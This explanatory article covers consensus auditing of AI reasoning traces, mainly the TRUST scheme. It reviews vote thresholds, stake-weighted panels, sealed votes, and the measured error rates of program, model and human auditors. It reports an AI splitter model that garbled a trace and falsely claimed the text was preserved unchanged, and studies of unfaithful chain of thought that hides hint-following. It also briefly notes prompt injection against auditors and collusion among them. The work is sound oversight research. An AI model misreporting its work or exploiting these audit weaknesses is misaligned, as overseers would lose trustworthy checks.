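# Verifying AI reasoning by consensus among independent auditors: vote thresholds, Byzantine fault bounds and where they fail

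## Why AI reasoning is audited, and why by several auditors

Auditing AI reasoning means checking the written steps by which a language model reaches an answer, as well as the answer itself. In an audit by consensus, several auditors vote on whether each step is sound, and a step passes if enough of them approve. An auditor may be a computer program, another language model or a person. *TRUST* (2026), a white paper by Huang, Tan and colleagues led from the University of North Carolina, sets out the most fully specified scheme of this kind.

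The text of the steps is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Models trained to reason write at length before they answer, restating the problem, trying an approach, checking it and sometimes dropping it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes them as models that "show their working". *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider term, externalized reasoning, for intermediate steps in any form that an observer can inspect, such as prose, symbols or a log of tool calls. Writing the steps down also helps the model reach the answer. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each word or piece of a word, too little for a long chain of dependent steps. By writing down intermediate results and reading them back, it can take as many steps as the problem needs.

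OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that watching a model's chain of thought works far better than watching only its actions and final outputs, which gives people who supervise models a practical reason to read the reasoning.

### Right answers from bad steps

Huang and colleagues use a clinical example to argue for auditing traces. Doctors use a score called CHA₂DS₂-VASc to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and to decide who should take anticoagulants. Its eight rules add 1 point each for high blood pressure, diabetes, heart failure, vascular disease, female sex and an age of 65 to 74, and 2 points each for a previous stroke and an age of 75 or more. The patient in the example is a 58-year-old man who weighs 85 kg and whose creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, is 1.4 mg/dL. His notes record high blood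 pressure and diabetes but none of the other conditions, so the correct score is 2.

Two traces reach that score and recommend anticoagulation. One goes through the eight rules in order and takes each fact from the notes. The other contains four errors.

| Error in the flawed trace | Why the score survives | Patient for whom it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the weight (85), then the creatinine (1.4), against the age-75 rule | At 58 the rule adds nothing anyway | A man of 80 loses 2 points |
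| Skips the rule for ages 65 to 74 | 58 is outside the range | A man of 70 loses 1 point |
| Infers high blood pressure from the creatinine, though the notes state it | The patient does have high blood pressure | The same man with normal creatinine loses 1 point |
| Judges vascular disease and sex in one step | Both add nothing | None, if the trace reads both facts correctly |

Huang and colleagues write that the errors cancel out, but strictly, each one just happens to leave this patient's score unchanged. The fourth is barely an error, since the model reads both facts correctly and adds the right number, and a reasonable auditor might accept it. The first is much worse than it looks. No patient's creatinine is anywhere near 75 in these units, so a model that applied that check consistently would never give the age points to anyone over 75. Anyone who checked only the final score would pass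 both traces.

The example is invented, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, 27% to 38% of model outputs had a correct answer and a wrong reason. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that, across 10,734 traces, between 50% and 69% of the correct answers from three small models rested on flawed reasoning. That range depends on the study's own quality score and its cutoff of 0.8. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label every step of 437 traces, and 49.5% of the traces with at least one unsupported step still ended in the right answer. They had chosen the 437 traces because automated judges disagreed about them, so hard cases are overrepresented. The three figures measure different things and none is a general rate, but all of them are too large to be explained by a few unusual cases.

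### What an audit of the text can establish

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two properties of a trace, validity and faithfulness, and a trace can have either without the other. A trace is valid if each step is correct by the rules of its subject and the steps fit together and support the conclusion. It is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on to reach its answer.

An auditor can check whether reasoning is valid. A program can redo the arithmetic, and a reader can compare a claimed fact with the patient's notes or check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Nwadike and colleagues prefer mechanical checks wherever they exist and treat a judge working from a rubric as weaker evidence. Validity can still be hard to judge. *From Small to Large* (2026) includes two models' answers to the same medical question that are alike in length, form and confidence but differ on one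 anatomical fact, which makes one of them wrong.

Auditors cannot check faithfulness directly, because they see the text and not the computation behind it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how much a model's answer depends on the text. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of the trace (changing a 2 to a 7, say), removed everything after it and had the model continue. On school maths problems, Gemma-2-9B followed the altered step to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases. In 94.5% it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so that step had not determined the outcome. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, the model went wrong 40.9% of the time. Whether a recovery counts as silent or as an open correction depends on the instructions given to the judging model, but the share of wrong answers does not. All three models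 in the study are small and now old, so the exact rates may not carry over to current ones.

The problem persists in large models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. It planted hints about a user's preferences, such as a political leaning, and checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Every model recorded the decision less often when the hint came through a tool, for instance in retrieved emails, than when it was in the user's message. Every model also recorded it less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material. The paper then tested how well two language models could detect when an answer had followed the hint. For the newer of the two, access to the trace detectably helped only when the hint was in the user's message.

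Rates of unfaithful reasoning are lower without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested models on pairs of questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", asked separately. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such reasoning reached 13% in one production model and was 0.04% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning mode on.

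*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) proposes another way to look for unfaithful traces. Its detector uses hidden states, the numbers inside the model as it writes, which the owners of many leading models do not share. Some reasoning may also never be written down, and auditors who see only text cannot vote on it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique for operating outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models.

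How much this matters depends on what the audit is for. Nwadike and colleagues argue that imperfect faithfulness is something to measure and improve, not a reason to give up on traces. A valid derivation from the notes is enough to show a hospital that this patient's score is right, however the model reached it, but not that the model will score the next patient correctly. The warning that Huang and colleagues draw from their example is about future patients. It holds only if the model really does confuse age with creatinine when it computes the score, which the trace alone cannot prove. A clean trace does not prove that the model's method is sound, either.

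### The case against a single auditor

When a user wants to check that reasoning is valid, the usual practice is to have a single language model audit it. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in the first *TRUST* paper, call a lone auditor a "single point of failure", whether it is a model or a human expert.

Huang and colleagues worry partly about bias. Their 2026 paper notes that language models acting as judges favour answers in certain positions, longer answers, and the output of their own model family. If there is only one judge, its biases affect every verdict. A lone auditor is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a reasoning trace. If the auditor follows those instructions, no other auditor can catch the error. And when the company that sells a model also runs the audit, or hires whoever does, outsiders have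 to take its word for the result. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research for the biases and the attacks, so their list identifies known hazards but doesn't measure how often a single auditor fails.

Some researchers already use small panels for the first of these reasons. *CLORE* (2026), a study of efficient reasoning, averages the ratings of three commercial models to reduce the bias of any one judge. For *GRACE*, Pham and colleagues had three models judge each step and took the majority view. TRUST also addresses attack and ownership by having auditors stake money and by keeping a public record of their verdicts.

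### Votes, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

A panel usually judges a trace in segments. A person or program first cuts the trace into pieces small enough to judge separately. Each segment gets a number of seats, and the auditor in each seat votes pass or fail. The vote threshold is the share of pass votes a segment needs, and the quorum is the number of votes needed to reach that share. TRUST sets the threshold at 0.66, so a segment with five equally weighted seats needs four passes. The verdict on the whole trace depends on the segment results.

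The panel can certify a flawed segment or trace (a false pass) or refuse a sound one (a false rejection). In the clinical example, a false pass would let a hospital rely on a scoring method that fails older patients, while a false rejection would throw out a correct calculation, which someone would then have to spend time redoing. Raising the vote threshold makes false passes less likely but false rejections more likely. One mistaken auditor is enough to block a sound segment if all five must approve, and enough to certify a flawed one if a single approval will do.

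It therefore matters which mistake a guarantee covers. Huang and colleagues list "provable safety" first among their guarantees, and they use the term for a bound on the chance that a valid trace fails, which limits false rejections. Most people would expect "safety" to mean a limit on false passes.

Auditors also need to define carefully what counts as a flawed trace. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) tracks how errors in the traces of reasoning models relate to the final answer. Of these errors, 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had backtracked. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and the remaining 6.0% fed into a right one. A panel that fails a trace for any error would therefore reject a good deal of sound reasoning.

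### Independent errors, and two older theories

Several auditors are better than one only if they do not all make the same mistakes. Two auditors err independently when one being wrong about a segment does not change the chance that the other is wrong too. If two auditors are each wrong on one segment in 20 and their errors are independent, both are wrong on about one segment in 400. If they are always wrong on the same segments, both are wrong on one in 20, which is no better than using one auditor.

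Secret voting stops auditors from copying each other, but it does not make them independent in this sense, because two models with similar training can still make the same mistake. The three judges that Pham and colleagues used were unanimous on 79.2% of steps, and two of the three came from the same family, Qwen. Their agreement may mean that they were right, or partly that they think alike, and nobody can tell which from the votes alone. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes independent errors and that language models may in practice make similar ones.

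Certifying reasoning by vote draws on two bodies of theory. The Marquis de Condorcet began the study of jury theorems in 1785 by asking when a group of honest but fallible voters is more reliable than one of them. He assumed that each voter is right more often than not, errs independently of the others and never lies. In their 1982 paper on the Byzantine generals, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagine commanders around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. A participant with a Byzantine fault, named after that story, may behave in any way, including lying, staying silent, telling different things to different people or colluding with others. Byzantine fault tolerance requires that such participants be few enough and that everyone else follow the procedure correctly, which Condorcet's fallible voters cannot guarantee. TRUST has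 to cope with both honest errors and deliberate ones, because Huang and colleagues suppose that an honest human auditor is wrong about 30% of the time and that up to 10% of human auditors vote wrongly on purpose.

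## How a reasoning trace is split, assigned and voted on

TRUST takes a trace from submission to verdict in six stages. A provider, meaning a model company or a customer with a trace to check, submits the trace, and the system batches it with traces from other providers. Batching hides whose model wrote a trace, making it harder for auditors to favour one company's product. A language model then splits the trace into segments. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, draws a panel of auditors for each segment. The auditors file sealed votes and later open them. The contract counts the votes, then pays some auditors and fines others.

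### From text to graph

Huang and colleagues convert the trace into a graph whose nodes are the segments and whose links show how one segment bears on another. Links are one-way and cannot form a loop, so auditors can always tell which segment rests on which. Each node belongs to one of five levels. The goal is the problem to solve, a strategy is a general approach, and a tactic is a specific method for carrying it out. A step is one self-contained piece of reasoning, and an operation is a single calculation, code run or tool call.

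Their worked example is the integral ∫x²eˣ dx. The model solves it using integration by parts, the rule ∫u dv = uv − ∫v du, which replaces one integral with an easier one. It has to apply the rule twice to eliminate the x². The trace is split into 11 nodes.

| Level | What the node states | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Compute ∫x²eˣ dx | Language model |
| Strategy | Integrate by parts twice | Language model |
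| Tactic | First use: u = x², dv = eˣ dx | Language model |
| Tactic | Second use: u = 2x, dv = eˣ dx | Language model |
| Step | du = 2x dx, v = eˣ | Program |
| Step | First use gives x²eˣ − ∫2xeˣ dx | Language model |
| Step | du = 2 dx, v = eˣ | Program |
| Step | Second use gives 2xeˣ − ∫2eˣ dx | Language model |
| Operation | ∫2eˣ dx = 2eˣ + C | Program |
| Operation | Combined answer: x²eˣ − 2xeˣ + 2eˣ + C | Program |
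| Operation | Differentiate the answer and compare with x²eˣ | Program |

Computer algebra software can do the last check almost instantly. Differentiating the answer gives back x²eˣ, which proves the answer is right whatever the other ten panels decide. Their votes matter only for judging whether the reasoning was sound. A diagnosis or a legal argument has no such final test, so an audit of one has to rely on the votes.

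The links come in five kinds. A "decomposes to" link joins a node to the finer nodes that carry it out, and "depends on" marks a segment that needs an earlier result. "Enables" is weaker and covers things like useful context. "Validates" joins a self-check to whatever it checks, and "contradicts" marks two segments that conflict. A trace with an unresolved contradiction fails. When a node fails, TRUST also marks every node that depends on it as invalid, without a separate vote. This avoids attributing an earlier mistake to a later step. It also saves work, but only if auditors wait for the earlier verdict, and in the integral example the programs start on all five of their nodes at once.

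Huang and colleagues use GPT-4, or models trained for the job, to build the graph in five passes. The model sorts the text into levels, cuts each level into segments and rates their difficulty, then looks for links between segments, partly by using phrases such as "therefore" and "let me verify". It then assigns each segment a type of auditor and checks the finished graph for loops and stray nodes.

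### Choosing the kind of auditor

Programs check operations. Language models check easy and medium steps, and people check hard ones. Tactics, strategies and goals go to a language model or a person, depending on how much expertise they need. In medicine, law and finance, TRUST sends ambiguous nodes to a more expensive kind of auditor. The idea is to use exact, cheap checks wherever they exist and to save people for questions of judgement. Huang and colleagues give these figures:

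| Auditor | Share of nodes | Cost per check | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 60–70% | $0.001–0.01 | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Language model | 25–35% | $0.01–0.10 | 1–5 seconds |
| Person | 5–10% | $1–10 | Minutes to hours |

People handle fewer than one node in ten but account for about 95% of the cost, at the middle of each range and with panels of equal size. The prices are uncertain, since elsewhere the same paper puts a program at $0.01 to $0.05 per segment and a human review at $0.50 to $2.00.

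The published examples do not follow the routing rule closely. In the integral example, programs get 5 of the 11 nodes, and two of those are steps, which the rule gives to language models or people. That exception is sensible, since differentiating x² takes no judgement. Two examples in the 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues have 14 nodes each, and programs get 12 nodes in one and 7 in the other. The second is a school problem about a bakery's profits, and in one step the model double-checks its own simple sums. The splitter rated that step low in complexity but assigned it to a person. At these prices, a few such assignments would cost more than all of the programs' work.

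Huang and colleagues estimate that a trace that needs no human review takes 7.5 seconds, against about 5.2 seconds for a single language model judge. Splitting takes 2.1 seconds and the language models' checks take 3.0. The breakdown omits the time auditors get to file and open their votes. The splitting estimate also seems low compared with their 2025 paper, which put each of the five splitting passes at 30 to 90 seconds with a general-purpose model, or 2.5 to 7.5 minutes in all. They suggested using a small model trained only to split traces, which may explain the difference.

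The 2026 paper also puts the share of cases that need no human review at about 90%, which is hard to reconcile with its own table. If 5% to 10% of nodes went to human reviewers and those nodes were spread randomly across traces, only 31% to 57% of 11-node traces would need no human review. The 90% figure can hold for whole traces only if the difficult nodes are concentrated in a few of them.

### Drawing the panel

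The smart contract draws each panel at random from the available auditors of the right kind, with each auditor's chance of selection proportional to the money it has staked. The draw uses a verifiable random function, which produces a random result and a proof that anyone can check. Random selection stops a provider from choosing its own auditors and makes it hard for an attacker to get an accomplice onto a particular trace.

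Weighting the draw by stake keeps one person in an open network from collecting most of the seats by registering under a thousand names, since dividing one stake among those names gains nothing. But it also means that wealthier auditors judge more segments. The formula has no term for expertise, so as written it could assign a hard medical step to a lawyer. Huang and colleagues' description in the 2025 paper is better on this point because the contract assigns auditors by both stake and expertise.

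### Sealed votes and the tally

TRUST uses a procedure called commit and reveal to keep votes secret until every auditor has filed one. To file a vote, an auditor adds a random string to it, runs both through a hash function and publishes the result. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that nobody can practically reverse. Without the random string, anyone could compute the fingerprints of the only two possible votes, "pass" and "fail", and see which one matched.

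When the filing window closes, each auditor publishes the vote and the string, and the contract checks that they produce the fingerprint filed earlier. Auditors who don't publish their votes lose their stake for that round. Without this penalty, they could watch the first votes come out and stay silent if they were on the losing side.

Sealing the votes is meant to stop auditors from copying each other. An auditor who could see earlier votes could follow the majority without reading the trace, and a panel of five might then contain only one independent opinion. Sealing cannot stop auditors from privately agreeing on a verdict beforehand.

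To save time, Huang and colleagues (2025) suggest inviting more auditors than a segment needs and accepting only the fastest valid responses. This would weaken the random draw, because the panel would no longer be a random sample of the auditors invited. Auditors who vote without reading respond fastest, so this rule would favour those that sealed votes are meant to discourage.

Once the votes are open, the contract adds up the stakes of the auditors who voted to pass the segment. The segment passes if they hold at least 66% of the panel's total stake, and a weighted sum of segment results then feeds into the verdict on the trace. Stake therefore affects both the draw and the tally. In a panel of five where four auditors have equal stakes, the fifth can block a segment alone with slightly more than twice the stake of each of the others, and can certify one alone with about eight times as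 much. Huang and colleagues mention caps on stakes as a remedy, but they treat every seat as equal in their probability formulas, so the guarantees they derive do not cover panels with unequal stakes.

When a segment fails, TRUST can delete it and everything that depends on it, tell the model what was wrong, and have the model rewrite that part. The new version goes through the same audit, for up to five rounds by default. This takes much less work than starting over when the error comes late in the trace, but it also gives flawed reasoning several chances to pass. If every version were flawed and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five would pass is about 23%.

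### What the public sees and what auditors see

TRUST publishes its records on a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers so that nobody can alter it without being noticed. The ledger holds the sealed votes, the verdicts, the list of who judged which segment, and a fingerprint of the whole graph. The text of the trace is encrypted and stored elsewhere. Anyone can therefore recount the votes and confirm that no verdict has changed, but outsiders cannot judge whether a panel was right because they cannot read the segments.

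Splitting keeps the trace private from the auditors. Model companies worry that a rival could copy their model by training on its reasoning traces. TRUST encrypts each node with its own key, and an auditor receives only the keys to the assigned node and its immediate parents in the graph.

Huang and colleagues state that colluding auditors cannot reconstruct a full trace if they make up less than a third of the network. Keys are divided into shares so that a small group cannot assemble a key it was never given, but auditors can still pool the text they have legitimately decrypted. If a group holds close to a third of the seats of every kind and each node has a panel of five, the group will have at least one member on about 87% of the panels. With 11 nodes, it will have a member on every panel in about one trace in five. These figures do not count the parent nodes that its members can also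 read.

Auditors also need context to judge a segment, and each piece of context reveals more to them. The audit form in Huang and colleagues' 2025 paper gives a human auditor the full problem, the earlier step that the segment relies on, the segment itself and the conclusions that follow from it. In the clinical example, an auditor checking whether the patient has high blood pressure has to see the patient's notes.

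### Errors that span segments

Huang and colleagues concede that auditors may miss an error spread over several segments when each segment looks valid by itself. They expect the links in the graph to reduce the problem but not to remove it.

In the flawed stroke score, for example, the model skipped the rule for ages 65 to 74. No segment contains the omission, so the auditors of the other rules could each do their work perfectly and never notice it. Huang and colleagues show a TRUST audit catching the omission, but under their access rule only some auditors could notice it. The auditor who checks the final sum is the most likely to do so, provided that the splitter has linked all the rules to that sum.

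Errors can also arise when a word or symbol changes its meaning between segments. In one of the 2025 paper's examples, a crew builds a third of a tunnel at its normal speed. New equipment then raises the speed by 20%, but the crew works only 80% of its former hours. The job takes 185 days, and the question is how long it would have taken without these changes. If "speed" means progress per hour, daily output falls to 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its old level, and the answer is 180 days. Suppose a trace calculates the 0.96 in one segment but treats the 20% gain as progress per day in a later one. The arithmetic in both segments is correct, but the trace's answer is 208 days. An auditor needs to see the two segments together to find the mistake.

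### Errors made by the splitter

The same tunnel problem shows a more basic weakness, which is that the model splitting the trace can change its answer. Huang and colleagues print the full output of that model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as an example of their method. The original trace is correct and ends in 180 days, but the finished graph ends in "approx 365 days".

Although instructed to copy exact passages from the trace, the model rewrites the steps in its first pass as a numbered list in its own words. The numbers are still right. In the last pass, it replaces (2/3)/0.96, which is about 0.694, with 5/8, which is 0.625. It then gets the crew's daily progress slightly wrong, at 0.0054 of the tunnel, and turns that figure into a total of 365 days, although 1/0.0054 is about 185.

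The model's own quality check missed all of this. Its report states that the text of all 14 segments "has been preserved unchanged". It also lists no loops, although the step that computes the time for the last two-thirds of the tunnel and another calculation link to each other. The report gives a total of 28 links, but the model listed 36.

Honest auditors would fail several of these segments, and TRUST would reject a sound trace. Adding auditors to a panel would not help, because they would all read the same altered text. It would be more dangerous if the splitter corrected a faulty step while copying it, because the auditors would then certify reasoning that the model never wrote. The fingerprint on the blockchain does not protect against this, since it only proves that nobody changed the segments after the splitter filed them.

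This is a single example from a 2025 model, so it does not establish an error rate, and newer models probably copy text more reliably. A simple program could also compare each segment with the original trace word for word and reject any that did not match. This would catch altered text, but not missing links or badly placed cuts.

### Other designs that combine language models

Most networks of this kind vote on answers. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which every language model answers the user's question and sends its answer to the others. The models then vote for the best complete response, and the network records the winner on a blockchain. To save time, the design groups the models into clusters and lets only the core members vote.

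This network weights each model's vote by how good its responses have been and how far the other models trust it, whereas TRUST weights votes by money. The network's method seems a better guide to which votes should count more, but the models supply the scores, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious model may rate the others dishonestly. The models' own responses also compete with the ones they judge. Because the models vote on whole responses, a right answer with bad reasoning can win.

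Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, examine reasoning steps with one auditor instead of a panel. Several models solve the same problem, and the system splits their traces into steps. It then merges steps that mean nearly the same thing, forming a tree that branches where the traces diverge. At each branching point, the auditor reads the shared reasoning so far and the next few steps along each path, then picks the better-supported path. On average, this was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote.

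The auditor in this design sees all the reasoning that leads to a disagreement, so it is more likely than a TRUST auditor to notice an error that spans several steps. It skips steps that all the models agree on, which reduces the work of auditing. But if every model makes the same mistake, the tree doesn't branch there and the auditor never examines it.

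## How often computational, language-model and human auditors are wrong

The guarantees in TRUST depend on an honest error rate for each kind of auditor, which is how often an auditor who tries to judge correctly misjudges a segment. Huang and colleagues set this rate at 0 for programs, 0.05 for language models and 0.30 for people. They call these values representative and apply them to every segment, whatever its subject or difficulty.

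Each single error rate combines false passes and false rejections, but predicting how a panel will behave requires knowing the two rates separately. Huang and colleagues put the share of correct segments at 70% to 85%, depending on the task, so an auditor who approved everything without reading it would be wrong only 15% to 30% of the time. That is no worse than the error rate they assume for an honest person, yet this auditor would never catch an error.

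### Programs

It is reasonable to treat the error rate as 0 for the simplest checks, such as a program that adds up a stroke score or differentiates x². But many checks also compare a result with a reference answer, which can cause errors because the same number can be written as different strings, such as "1/2" and "0.5".

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of the programs and models that mark AI answers during training. When programs compare maths answers by fixed rules, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they reject 7% to 14% of right answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65%. The rejection rate depends heavily on the settings. In one audit, four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms. One checker also accepted any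 answer that was off by one if the correct number was 10,000 or more, presumably because it tolerated small relative differences.

Programs that test code tend to make the opposite error and accept faulty code, since it can pass every test someone thought to write. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker took real software bugs and looked for wrong fixes that would still pass the official tests. After repeated attempts, it found one for 28.5% of the bugs.

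The computer's arithmetic was correct in all these cases. The errors arose because people had told it to check something slightly different from what they wanted to know.

### Translating reasoning into a formal statement

A formal checker determines exactly whether a statement written in a mathematical or programming language holds, but the reasoning must first be translated into that statement, usually by a language model. TRUST's programs also depend on a translation. In the tunnel problem, a program given the segment that the splitter had altered would have calculated correctly but used the wrong fraction.

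Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, measured how often two translations of the same text match. GPT-4.1-mini read the eligibility criteria of 96 clinical trials to extract numerical limits, such as those on age and body mass index. It read each text twice, with no access to its other reading. It wrote a formal condition from one reading in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and a program to decide who was eligible from the other. Dafny then checked whether the program and the condition always gave the same result.

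The two readings agreed in 54 of the 91 cases that Maji could compare (59.3%). They set incompatible limits in 26.4% of cases, and in 14.3% one reading left out criteria that the other included. Agreement fell as the texts grew more complex, from 78.6% for texts with one to three limits to 15.4% for those with eight or more. In an earlier version of the experiment, both sides worked from the same list of extracted limits, and the check succeeded at the first attempt in 50 of 52 cases. This suggests that most of the disagreement came from reading the text rather than from writing the code.

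The two readings came from different prompts, which would produce some disagreement by itself. One prompt asked for the literal wording and the other for what a patient must satisfy given the trial's intent. Maji also had no correct translations to compare them with. But if each text has one right reading, at least one of the two was wrong in 40.7% of cases, so their average error rate was at least 20%. A newer pair of models, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, agreed in only 34.4% of cases.

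Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, did have a standard for comparison. The title stands for Formal Context Protocol, a method of checking AI-written work against the original request. In its hardware study, language models translated the written requirements for four circuit designs into formal properties. Only 44 of the 98 translations meant the same as reference versions that Shashank had validated by machine. Shashank then used the models' translations to check designs that broke some of the requirements, and the proofs succeeded for 56 of the 244 broken requirements. Those proofs were valid, but the properties they proved did not match the written requirements. An auditor of this kind would pass 23% of such faults, although the TRUST formulas give it an error rate of 0.

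Shashank also had three Claude models write programs for ten tasks, along with tests to check them, and planted a contradiction in every request. One request asked for a checkout function with free shipping from $50, and also required that adding items never lower the total. With shipping included, a $49.99 basket costs $54.98 and a $50 basket costs $50, so no program could obey both rules. All 30 programs violated the request but passed their own tests, because each model wrote tests that matched its own way of resolving the contradiction. The models named the contradiction in 25 of their 30 summaries, so the result does not show that program and tests shared a misreading every time. It does show that the tests were a poor check, since a user who saw only that 745 tests had passed would not learn that the program broke a rule.

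### When a formal proof replaces the vote

A panel does not need to vote on the steps of an argument written entirely as a formal proof. In Lean, a language for writing such proofs, a small core program called the kernel checks every inference. Once the kernel accepts a proof, asking auditors whether a step is valid can only add errors.

The formal statement may still not mean what the user asked. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five collections of formal problems that produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were vacuously true and statements that nobody could prove. They also cite a system that translated ordinary answers into formal statements before proving them. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right. A panel can still help check the meaning, and it only has to read a statement of perhaps a few lines instead of a proof of several thousand.

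A Lean proof found by a different route shows that the conclusion is true but, like the final check in the integral example, doesn't show whether the model's own reasoning is valid. To judge that reasoning, an auditor has to read the prose or have it translated into Lean. A proof checker also can't establish that the patient in the stroke example has high blood pressure, only what follows if he does.

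### Language models

Huang and colleagues assume that language models err on 5% of segments, but the error rates in their own experiment were six to ten times that. On 200 reasoning traces with known errors, six models auditing alone were right between 52.1% and 67.7% of the time, which means they erred 32% to 48% of the time. A model's error rate also depends on the material it judges. DeepSeek-R1-8B, the best auditor in the first test, was right only 15.2% of the time in a second test on traces from four subject areas.

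These models were small, with at most 20 billion parameters, and some small models do better on an easier task. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), 16 models of up to 14 billion parameters marked other models' solutions as correct or incorrect. This task was easier because the judges could see the reference answer, which an auditor of new reasoning cannot. The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time, so it still made twice as many errors as TRUST assumes. The top judges were right 92% to 97% of the time on maths and 76% to 80% of the time on a test of everyday common sense.

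In most of those errors, the judge accepted a wrong answer. The share was 60% to 65% for the three best judges when they gave quick one-word verdicts. Right answers usually outnumber wrong ones, so the difference in error rates is larger than that share suggests. If four-fifths of the solutions were right, a judge with these figures would reject about 5% of the right solutions and accept about a third of the wrong ones.

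More thinking did not reliably fix this. Of the 13 judges that Laddha and colleagues tested with and without lengthy reasoning, eight did worse on maths with it. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, fell from 96.0% to 85.5% on school maths problems. Its new errors were concentrated on solutions that were partly right but ended in a wrong answer. Laddha and colleagues think the judge followed the plausible steps and deferred to them, which is worrying because an auditor has to check plausible steps.

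### Frontier models and flawed proofs

Larger models also accept bad reasoning, at least when it is sophisticated. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 proofs written by language models for university-level problems. Experts with doctoral training in mathematics marked each proof as valid or invalid and located the errors. Kong and colleagues then gave 11 models the same task. The table shows the results for five of them, including gpt-oss-120b, which garbled the tunnel problem when splitting it.

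| Model | Sound proofs rejected | Flawed proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed, or rejected for the wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21.1% | 26.7% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% | 60.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 65.0% |

On an even mix of sound and flawed proofs, GPT-5.5 would be wrong 24% of the time, nearly five times the rate in TRUST. Claude Opus 4.8 is excellent at accepting sound proofs but close to useless at catching flawed ones. These error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary work, because Kong and colleagues kept only proofs on which a screening model had given inconsistent verdicts. Newer models have since come out. Still, audits are meant to catch flawed proofs that look right.

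When GPT-5.5 rejected a flawed proof, it explained the error inadequately about a quarter of the time (last column). This matters when TRUST has a model rewrite a failed segment, because a model that followed such an explanation might rewrite the wrong step.

Auditors can still misjudge a proof when they check it in small pieces. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared several checkers on 10 invalid and 11 valid proofs. Ordinary checkers based on GPT-5.4 repeatedly approved invalid proofs and rejected valid ones on pedantic grounds. A version that checked proofs sentence by sentence also failed. A stricter checker, which held every step to explicit constraints and had to confirm a flaw before reporting it, found the error in all 10 invalid proofs and approved 8 of the 11 valid ones. These rates are rough because there were only 21 proofs,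 but the contrast suggests that what an auditor must do with each piece matters more than the size of the piece.

### How far the bias towards acceptance goes

The bias towards acceptance is common but not universal. In a proof-checking test from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), wrong approvals were rarer than wrong rejections. DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 sound proofs, and the much stronger GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of them. Gemini 3.1 passed none of the flawed proofs in this test, but Gemini 3.1 Pro passed half of those that Kong and colleagues collected. A model that is strict on one kind of proof may therefore be lenient on another, so an operator has to test an auditor on the material it will judge to learn whether it errs towards acceptance or rejection.

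Error rates also depend on the strength of the model that wrote the answer and the difficulty of the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge working without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, presumably because stronger models make more convincing mistakes. The same judge rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter.

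TRUST's practice of sending hard steps to people should help. A 5% error rate is plausible for an easy step in school maths, but much less plausible for the strategies and tactics that TRUST also gives to language models, or for any segment written by a model stronger than its auditors. The formulas also use the same rate for false passes and false failures, so they understate the risk of a false pass when auditors tend to approve.

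### People

The assumed rate of 0.30 need not mean that people are worse auditors than language models, since people get the hardest segments. In the one test where Huang and colleagues compared the two directly, people did better. They had 15 doctoral students in computer science check AI-written solutions to 10 school maths problems. The human audit had an F1 score of 0.77, and six language models working alone scored between 0.30 and 0.50. (F1 is a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.)

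An F1 score does not convert directly into an error rate, but Huang and colleagues also report a Brier score, the average squared distance between a verdict and the truth. The human audit scored 0.34. If its verdicts were yes or no, it was wrong 34% of the time, close to the assumed 30%. Ten school problems are far too few to establish the error rate, and a rate measured on school maths is weak evidence of the rate on a hard step in a diagnosis.

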